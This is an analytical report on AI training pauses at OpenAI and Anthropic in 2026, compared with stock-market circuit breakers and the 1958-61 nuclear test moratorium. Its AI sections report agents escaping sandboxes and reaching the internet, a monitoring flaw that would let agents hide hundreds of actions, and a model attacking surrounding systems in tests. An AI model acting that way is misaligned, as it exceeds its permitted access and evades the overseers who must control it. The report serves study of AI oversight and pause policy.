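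OpenAI had said that the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more *red-teaming* (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). It had also said that it would not resume training the model involved in the incident at all. By its own account, it met these terms. It added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the agent's access. It also had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and restarted.

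The red-teaming condition was weak because OpenAI only had to carry out the tests. It had not said publicly what results would justify a restart or prolong the pause. When red-teamers find many holes, it may mean that they were thorough and the system is now much safer, or that many more holes remain. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but the unusually capable agents it was worried about may be able to exploit harder routes. A stronger condition would have required a new round of attacks after the repairs, in which a stated amount of effort produced no undetected escape.

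On 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the summary in the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include monitoring that alerts a person and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm, and storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Storing transcripts this way would help an outside investigator, who otherwise has to trust the company's records. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it is still building towards.

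OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, comes closer to a standing restart rule. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it moves to customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors are further from the daily pressure to ship than the research teams are, but no outsider makes the decision.

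### What outsiders could check

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling models that may not be trustworthy, have been able to examine OpenAI unusually closely. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The two organisations reported this on 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced that training had resumed. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

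The reviewers had enough access to find a serious weakness that OpenAI's staff had apparently missed, which is good evidence that outside review is worth having. But they still could not vouch for the repairs three weeks after training restarted, and OpenAI's published conditions for ending the pause did not require the reviewers' agreement.

Anthropic also restarted before its incidents had been independently reviewed. By 31 August it had resumed outside hacking tests and most of its reinforcement learning, while it was still planning to work with METR on the review. It published the practices it now expects of testers. Tests should run without internet access by default, the tester should check the sandbox before every evaluation, and a monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. Outside testers would know whether they had adopted these practices, so this was one of the few restart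 conditions that someone other than Anthropic could observe.

The case for letting outsiders examine the evidence is stronger when a company's own tests have failed. Anthropic admitted in a later assessment of its incidents that its audits before release had not revealed *misalignment* (behaviour its developers did not intend) of this severity. It has added tests for the behaviours it missed, but says that finding the most worrying ones before release remains difficult.

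OpenAI published more evidence for clearing Astra than for most of its other restarts. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier model. Outsiders can try something like the refusal test on a released model, but they would need special access to repeat the attack test. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests within a month of Astra's release, so evidence that justifies restarting work on one model does not automatically apply to the next.

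The delay at Anthropic is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post nevertheless accepts that the schedule moved. It reports that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. If the post is right about the filing, securities law gives investors some protection against an invented delay but very little against a premature restart, because Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

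There are signs that Anthropic is doing real work during the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others. The company also says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has said it will postpone pretraining again if the improvements fall short in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic itself will decide what counts as falling short.

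### Anthropic's weaker promise

A company that pauses alone also has no assurance that its competitors are being as careful. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic had changed its rules because of the same concern several months earlier.

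Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company's safeguards should keep up with its models' capabilities. The policy once promised a pause unconditionally, but Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, makes that promise depend on the company having a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. The company reasoned that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development, and the world might be no safer.

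The argument is serious, but it makes the promise nearly empty in a close race. Tech Trenches makes this objection to a June 2026 slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival also slowed down, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". Version 3.0 has a different condition but a similar weakness. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If a few months is not a significant lead, the promise will hardly ever bind Anthropic. If it is, Anthropic still has to judge its own lead, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

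However, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November, even though no incident had forced it to. That is a substantial delay if rivals are only months behind, and it suggests that the company will sometimes stop without a binding promise. But thezvi thought in late September that Anthropic's newest model had put it in a strong position, so it may have had little to lose by waiting. The old promise mattered most when Anthropic was behind its rivals or level with them, and we can infer little from the November delay about what it would do then.

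Anthropic is also trying out a small pause. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable. This gives human researchers time to study the new model first. The rule has a trigger published in advance and a definite end, which none of the pauses in the table had. However, safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research. Tech Trenches argues that this makes the rule easy to evade. The objection has some force because many techniques that make models safer also make them more useful, and outsiders would need to see the projects to check how Anthropic had classified them.

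Before the 2026 pauses, researchers had found that most companies' policies had weak rules on pausing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was that companies did not state a capability level at which they would pause development.

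The grades measure what companies wrote down, so a company could score badly and still behave well in an emergency. OpenAI's conduct in September is some evidence for this, since it stopped more work than its critics might have expected. But OpenAI had no written threshold, so nobody could have known beforehand that it would stop all training of its best models when an agent reached a chatbot, or can know whether it would do so again after the same event.

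### Letting any employee stop a run

Company-wide decisions tend to be slow, but the first hours of an incident can matter a great deal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes halts that staff can start themselves and that need senior approval only to continue. Such halts could help in those first hours.

The incident of 20 September is a good test of this idea because OpenAI had trouble stopping the run after its monitoring had raised an alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they were confused about whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had announced that it expected teams to pause any activity behind a highest-priority alert if they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this was a highest-priority alert,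 the delay was about five times as long as the rule allowed.

If the reviewer had had a clear right to halt the run, they could have stopped it immediately and argued about it later. That might not have prevented the first contact with the chatbot, but it would have given the agent less time to try something worse. The proposal would have changed much less about the longer pause, because stopping all work on OpenAI's most capable models would still have needed senior approval, and OpenAI did decide to stop. The senior people who must approve a longer halt at a company also answer to investors. An employee's halt could therefore lapse after a few hours even if the employee was right, unless someone independent could hear an appeal.

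The warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May are a harder case, because the right to stop a run is of little use to an employee who sees something odd but doesn't realise that it matters. The right would have to come with a short list of observations, such as an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't, that trigger a halt even if the person who notices them doesn't think they matter.

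## Stock-market trading halts

Stock exchanges have long had the kind of automatic stop that OpenAI's staff expected on 20 September but did not get. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady concluded that exchanges should design "coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance" instead of waiting for chaos to stop trading. The exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker in 1988.

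The US exchanges have had to revise their market-wide circuit breaker several times. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group from the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, recounts the history. The rule was first triggered on 27 October 1997, when a 4.54% fall in the Dow stopped trading for half an hour. Trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the total fall reached about 7% and closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, concluded that the thresholds were far too low, because the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because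 the crash came after the rule's 2:30 p.m. cutoff.

### The US rule

The current thresholds, in use since 2013, are a compromise between the earlier ones. They are based on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | From 9:30 a.m. until 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (Level 1) | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
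| 13% (Level 2) | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% (Level 3) | The market closes for the day | The market closes for the day |

Levels 1 and 2 can each trigger only one halt a day. If the index falls further after a 7% halt, trading continues until the fall reaches 13%. The 3:25 cutoff avoids a halt that would leave little time to reopen before the market closes at 4:00.

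Trading restarts with an auction, in which each exchange collects buy and sell orders for a share and looks for one price at which to match them. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), software on two of the company's exchanges accepts a price only within set limits. If it finds none, it widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. On the main New York exchange, a designated dealer can run the auction by hand. A share that has not reopened by 3:50 p.m. waits for the day's closing auction. After a 20% market fall, trading resumes at the usual time the next day.

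### The halt of 18 March 2020

The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The last halt, on 18 March, is the easiest to follow because the market had already been open for hours.

At 7:00 and again at 8:00 that morning, the system that distributes US share prices calculated the three index values that would trigger a halt and sent them to its subscribers. From 9:30 it checked the index every second. Prices rose at first, then began to fall around 10:45. As the index approached the 7% threshold, NYSE staff opened a conference call with other exchanges, clearing houses and regulators.

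The index crossed the threshold at 12:56:17. The system broadcast the breach, and the exchanges sent a halt message for every share they listed, more than 9,000 in all. Options exchanges halted trading too. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where futures on the index trade, did not receive the automatic feed, so its staff heard about the breach on the call and halted trading by hand about a minute later.

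NYSE announced that trading would restart at 1:11:17. During the halt, traders could cancel orders and, on most exchanges, enter new ones for the reopening auction. One exchange, Cboe's BZX, refused new orders for the shares it lists until about five minutes before the restart. The auctions began on time, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes. The index then fell as far as 9.83% below the previous close, short of the 13% drop that would have triggered a second halt, before recovering to end the day down 5.2%.

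The trigger was public in advance, and anyone could watch the index approach it. The evidence came from prices set by thousands of competing traders, which would be very hard for any one of them to fake. But one private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the official index. The MWCB Working Group called this a single point of failure, and the company said it would have an independent body run a second calculation.

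The halt applied equally to competitors, apart from the one-minute delay in Chicago. About 4,400 futures and options contracts were traded during such delays that month, even though CME was cooperating fully. The halt also had a set length, and trading restarted without any official having to declare the market safe.

Exchanges also rehearse the procedure. The price-data systems run tests four times a year, and a 2022 SEC document covers NYSE's proposal to require a report to the regulator after every real halt. Practice seems to have helped in 2020. Some industry experts doubted the first halt, which came within five minutes of the opening, but accepted the rule as they became familiar with it.

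### China's four-day rule

China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. A 5% rise or fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, would stop trading for 15 minutes, followed by an auction, according to the Hong Kong exchange's notice *New Circuit Breaker to Apply to Stock Connect's Northbound Trading* (2015). A 7% move would close the market for the day, as would a 5% move from 2:45 p.m. onward. The Chinese exchanges explained in a statement carried by Mondo Visione that the late-session rule was stricter because sharp swings usually come near the close.

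On 4 January, the first trading day, a 5% fall in the index had halted trading by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 a 7% fall had closed the market, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed at 9:57 and ended for the day at 9:58. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) counts 13 minutes of trading that day. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that night.

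A spokesman for the commission said the rule had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts blamed thresholds that were too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The commission could have learned this from the American halts of 1997, when a fall of about 5% also stopped trading and one of about 7% closed the market. The industry suspected that the small gap and the threat of closure encouraged selling.

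### The magnet effect

A trader who expects a trading halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If many traders do so, they push the price towards the threshold and cause the halt they feared. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models a stock market with a trading halt. A share pays a single dividend at the end of the day, and news about its size arrives continuously. The expected dividend D changes according to dD = μD dt + σD dZ, where μ is its average growth rate, σ is the strength of the random shocks, and dZ is the shock at each moment. One investor knows the true growth rate μ. The other believes it is μ + δ, where δ changes with recent news, so one of them is usually more optimistic. The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price. With α set at 0.07,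 the market closes at 93% of the opening price.

Without a circuit breaker, the share price is an average of what it would be under each investor's beliefs, weighted by their wealth. The optimist borrows money to buy more shares and sells some when bad news arrives. Nobody can sell once a circuit breaker has closed the market, so an investor with borrowed money could lose everything. The optimist will therefore hold shares through a closure only after paying off the debt, which requires selling shares to the pessimist at a pessimist's price. As a result, the price at closure reflects only the pessimist's beliefs, even if the pessimist owns very little of the market. The optimist expects this and starts selling early, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile.

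When the price is far from the threshold, the circuit breaker barely changes the chance of reaching it. As the price gets closer, the breaker raises that chance by more and more, until the price is so close that it would reach the threshold either way. A regulator who sets a threshold using data from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often trading will halt. The model also predicts fewer days with extremely large price swings, so the breaker's effect on volatility is mixed.

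The 2017 version of the model assumes a market that otherwise works perfectly, so it includes no panic that a halt could calm. Chen and colleagues find in the published version, written with Hao Xing, that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. The modelled closure also lasts until the end of the day, which fits China's 7% rule and the American 20% rule much better than a 15-minute halt.

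Chen's team then looked for the effect in trading of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that as the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely, and trading increased. But bad news also makes prices swing more, with or without a circuit breaker. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold in March 2020, but that it is hard to know what would have happened without a circuit breaker.

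Other researchers found no magnet effect that month. The MWCB Working Group points out that on 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then rose before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. On the other three days with halts, it continued to fall after trading resumed, which the group takes as a sign that the 7% threshold had not drawn prices towards it. This last argument is weak because a magnet effect would operate before the halt. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to rush to trade before the threshold was reached. The group had no data on the 20% threshold, where the model predicts the strongest effect.

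In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that traders held back before the March halts, whereas the magnet effect predicts that they would rush to trade. The federation represents exchanges, so it has some interest in the result. Evidence from independent researchers is mixed. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries that month. Price falls sped up before the limit, but in most cases trading volume dropped and the market became steadier. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds more volatility just after reopening but a stabilising effect overall. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, conclude that market-wide halts are too rare to settle the question.

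The magnet effect was probably weak at the American 7% threshold in 2020, but it may well have been strong in China, where the threshold for a second, much longer halt was only two percentage points beyond the first.

One remedy is to change the trigger. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, halting trading at a set level of volatility, rather than a set price, reduces the effect. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. He saw no obvious sign of this in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. But deciding whether trading is disorderly takes judgement, so his trigger would be less predictable, which is also why it would be harder to game.

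### Lessons for an AI pause

None of these studies is about AI, so their lessons for an AI pause are inferences. The most useful lesson is probably to start with a short halt and to require a much more serious finding for a much longer one. If a minor finding stopped work for a day and a slightly worse one stopped it for six months, developers would have a strong reason to rush after the first halt. Rehearsals would help too, as the confusion at OpenAI on 20 September suggests.

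The trigger is much harder to copy, because no measure of AI danger is comparable to a stock index. Exchanges want to slow the fall in the index itself, whereas a score on a hacking test is only a rough guide to what a model might do outside the test. The index is also public, but a developer near a published threshold could delay an evaluation or withhold a bad result.

A developer that expected a rival's model to trigger an industry-wide pause would also have a reason to finish its own training run or release its model first. Any written trigger, including those in the AI Kill Switch Act, could encourage this rush, and a similar one could occur as an international agreement nears its expiry. Regulators could reduce the incentive to hide results by having an independent verifier run the tests at unannounced times. They should also expect developers to behave differently once the threshold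 exists, so past incidents may be a poor guide to how often it will be crossed.

False alarms would be far more disruptive in AI than in stock trading. The four American trading halts of March 2020 lasted an hour in total, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. An exchange can use a crude trigger because a mistaken halt wastes only 15 minutes. A pause that idles thousands of chips for weeks needs either better evidence or a short first stage in which someone checks whether the alarm is real.

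The automatic restart is probably the feature of trading halts least suited to an AI pause. A halt mainly gives traders time to absorb news, and the exchange can reopen at a lower price without having repaired anything. But an agent that has found a way out of its sandbox can still use it 15 minutes later. The auction rule on NYSE's electronic exchanges may be a better model, since it sets an early restart time but allows short extensions when a stated condition is not met. An AI pause could work the same way if an independent verifier judged whether the condition was met.

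## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons. No treaty required this, and nobody had the authority to halt them as a stock exchange can halt everyone who trades on it. This moratorium was closer to a pause, because the Western governments promised to stop only for a limited time while they negotiated.

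### How testing stopped and restarted

The main public concern was fallout, the radioactive material that a nuclear explosion scatters through the air. In 1954 fallout from a huge American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. President Dwight Eisenhower also worried about his country's reputation. That year he told his advisers, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified US papers (Burr and Montford, 2003).

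On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the Americans were about to begin one, so Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick. But he proposed that scientists from both sides study whether anyone could police a ban. The scientists met in Geneva that summer.

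On 22 August, after the scientists had finished, Eisenhower offered to stop US nuclear tests for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, 1958). Under a treaty, the United States would then renew the pause one year at a time, provided that an inspection system was working and talks on wider arms control were making progress.

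The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed that talks would open on 31 October but wanted a permanent ban. Arkadev's *Letter Dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958) contains his reply, in which he called a one-year stop meaningless because a government needs a year to prepare its next series of tests anyway. Eisenhower's advisers had noticed the same problem in August, when they considered a nine-month stop. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the drawback that the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready to test again.

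All three countries tested heavily in the last weeks before the talks. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November. Eisenhower declared in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped as well. The moratorium therefore rested on separate promises, and each government could withdraw its own.

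In August 1959, the United States and Britain extended their suspension of testing by two months, to 31 December, because the talks needed more time, according to Time. The Soviet government responded that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did (The Press, *Atom Tests*, 1959). On 29 December, Eisenhower let the American promise lapse. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he said the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" but would announce any resumption in advance and continue weapons research in its laboratories. The Defense Department wanted to test, but Vice President Richard Nixon thought it would be hard to announce a new programme of tests without raising tensions before the approaching summit.

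By the summer of 1961, the new president, John F. Kennedy, and Khrushchev faced a crisis over West Berlin, and their armed forces were pressing them both to resume testing. The Soviet Union announced on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, that it would resume. US intelligence had learned of the announcement shortly beforehand, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The first Soviet test took place on 1 September. Kennedy ordered underground tests four days later (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first took place on 15 September. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests in three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

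### What the Geneva experts agreed

The scientists at the Conference of Experts in July and August 1958 saw little difficulty in detecting tests in the air or at sea. Instruments could pick up the sound waves, and aircraft could collect radioactive debris. But a deep underground test produces no debris at the surface, so the only signals were seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce.

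The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should first move down at some of them. This method requires clear recordings from several stations, and background noise easily hides the signal from a small explosion.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the experts settled on the size of the network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 to identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT). William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismic instruments, plus ten ships.

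The conference recommended a system based on Penney's design. It was meant to detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and to identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of unidentified events of about that size, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection. Western governments wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection automatically. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The experts also had very little evidence to support their calculations, because they had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier in 1957.

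### How new data reopened the question

The United States gathered more seismic data in October 1958 during Hardtack II, its last test series before the moratorium. US seismologists concluded from the data that they had overestimated Rainier's *magnitude*, the measure of how strongly an event shakes the ground. If small explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, many more earthquakes would look like possible hidden tests.

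On 5 January 1959, the chief US negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would identify 90% of events only above about 20 kilotons, not above five as previously estimated. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, up from an earlier estimate of 20 to 100. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the Soviets to see the change as "a breach of faith".

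Matters got worse when Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a country could cheat by muffling an underground test in a very large cavity. The surrounding rock would flex and spring back instead of deforming permanently, which would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion might then look like a one-kiloton explosion.

A White House panel under Lloyd Berkner was less pessimistic. It thought muffling could probably reduce an explosion's apparent size about tenfold, and that 100 instruments at each post instead of ten would make the first movement of the ground much easier to read. Another adviser, Robert Bacher, pointed out that muffling even a ten-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. But these answers meant a larger, more expensive system than the one the Soviets had accepted.

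For most of 1959, Soviet negotiators refused to consider the new data, partly because the instruments did not match those that the experts had specified. In November they agreed to another technical meeting. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, drew on the verbatim records and found that the scientists divided entirely by nationality. They argued over which readings to count, and each side fitted its own formula to the explosions. With *M* for magnitude, *Y* for the explosive force in kilotons, and logarithms to base ten, the formulas were:

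- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give nearly the same magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion (4.95 and 5.07) but differ more for a one-kiloton explosion (3.65 and 4.2). Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, the American formula implied many more false alarms.

| Disputed point | US scientists, 1959 | Soviet scientists, 1959 | Later evidence, from Richards and Zavales |
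|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton underground explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 | About 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at the main Soviet site |
| Earthquakes a year at least that strong | 25,000 | 3,000 | About 7,500 of magnitude 4 or more |
| Effect of a large cavity | Weakens the signal by up to 300 times | Little effect, or even a stronger signal | US tests with ordinary explosives in 1960 supported the theory, but with a factor below 300 |

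The Soviet scientists were closer to being right about the number of earthquakes, and the Americans about muffling. The later magnitude estimate for Nevada falls almost exactly halfway between their figures. Barth found no evidence that either delegation was arguing in bad faith. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, presented the muffling theory alongside Latter, which suggests that the US scientists were not just trying to block an agreement. The Soviets eventually conceded that the theory was sound but doubted that anyone could make it work in practice.

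### Why the agreement did not last

The experts had agreed on a detection network, but not on what to do if later data changed its expected performance. The head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, could therefore treat the experts' report as binding, while the Americans treated it as open to revision. A rule for admitting new data would have helped, especially one that covered how both sides could examine the original recordings and who would repeat the analysis.

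The new data also came only from American weapons tests. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground, so it had no comparable recordings. A more serious problem, according to Burr and Montford, was that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that several years passed before the error was discovered. Part of the estimate relied on earthquake records from 1932 and 1936. In 1962 American researchers used better records to lower the estimate for shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

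American scientists could be just as suspicious of Soviet evidence. In March 1960, the Soviets exploded 660 tons of TNT underground and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter refused to believe the report because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. By modern estimates, the Soviet claim was about right.

That spring, both governments accepted in principle a joint research programme that could have given them shared data. It was to include small nuclear explosions, but the Soviets worried that the Americans would use these to develop weapons. The two sides could not agree on safeguards, and the explosions never took place.

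More data would not necessarily have brought agreement quickly. In December 1961, an American test called Gnome, in a salt formation, produced unexpectedly strong signals, which made it easier to detect. But seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres when it was about 350 metres. Under rules the Soviets had proposed, an event at the estimated depth would have counted as an earthquake, and nobody could have inspected it.

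Richards and Zavales also think that governments were asking scientists to settle a political question. A seismologist can estimate how many small tests a network will miss, but not how many missed tests a country should tolerate. Khrushchev had his own reason to resist inspectors, who he later wrote would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Even perfect seismic data would therefore probably not have produced a complete ban.

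### How the 1963 treaty avoided the dispute

After the moratorium collapsed, the negotiators narrowed their disagreement over inspections but never resolved it. The United States had wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it was asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Even if they had agreed on a number in between, Kennedy would probably not have had enough votes in the Senate for a complete test ban.

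In July 1963 the three governments agreed to leave underground tests out of the treaty. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty provides for no inspectors or joint detection network, because each government expected to detect violations with its own equipment. It has no end date, but a country can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

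This was a sensible way around the evidence problem, but it allowed most weapons development to continue. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground explosions to the standard the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The governments had dropped the complete ban partly because of a technical problem that researchers largely solved within a few years.

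### Equal promises and unequal preparations

The moratorium covered the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, but not France, which exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union later gave French testing as one reason for resuming its own tests. The moratorium also left the United States with a technical lead, which American scientists who favoured a ban had counted among its advantages. That lead gave the Soviet armed forces a reason to want the moratorium to end.

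The same written limit could have affected the two sides unequally. In 1960 the negotiators discussed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons in Nevada. Later measurements put the equivalent yield at about ten kilotons there but only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, because seismic waves travel differently through different rock. The limit would have been about four times as strict for the Soviet Union, though neither side knew that at the time.

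During the moratorium, each government had only its own intelligence and instruments to check on the others. In April 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". Some American officers suspected secret tests, and that July a scientific panel could not rule them out. The lack of verification therefore weakened trust in the moratorium, whether or not anyone was cheating.

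The American end dates had little effect either. The United States extended its first deadline and let the second pass without testing. For the next 20 months, the moratorium depended mainly on the political damage that the first state to resume would suffer. *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)* (1961) quotes an Indian warning that any state that resumed would be "primarily responsible" for the consequences. Such pressure can work for a while, but the reasons to test were growing. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) lists missile defence and new high-yield and low-yield weapons among the Soviet motives that had strengthened over time.

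The restart arrangements were probably the worst part. Eisenhower had promised notice but not specified how much, and the Soviet Union began testing within two days of announcing that it would. None of the promises prohibited preparing for tests. A panel under Bethe later concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research for their 1961 series during the moratorium. If Khrushchev was right that a series took a year to prepare, the Soviets would have started preparing in about September 1960, while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva.

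American weapons laboratories continued their research too, but they were not allowed even to buy cable for tests, in case it looked like a plan to resume. This caution left them less ready, and when the moratorium ended they could manage only a small test at first. In March 1962, the United States proposed that heads of state regularly declare that no test preparations were under way and allow a set number of inspections at declared test sites. That would have addressed the problem better than a promise of notice, because a government can prepare in secret for months and then give notice the day before.

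### Did the moratorium fail?

Project Syndicate's 2011 commentary *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* calls the moratorium "fragile from its very beginning" because weapons establishments were pushing to resume testing. Burr and Montford consider the 1963 test ban treaty a public-health success but also a sign of "a deeper failure" to agree on a complete ban. Barth attributes the treaty in large part to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both sides into a more serious effort.

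There is also a good case that the moratorium helped. In April 1959, Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere and the ocean, an early version of the eventual treaty. The Geneva dispute also led the US government to spend far more on seismology, which had received about $0.7 million a year in national support before 1960. That research gave later negotiators much better evidence.

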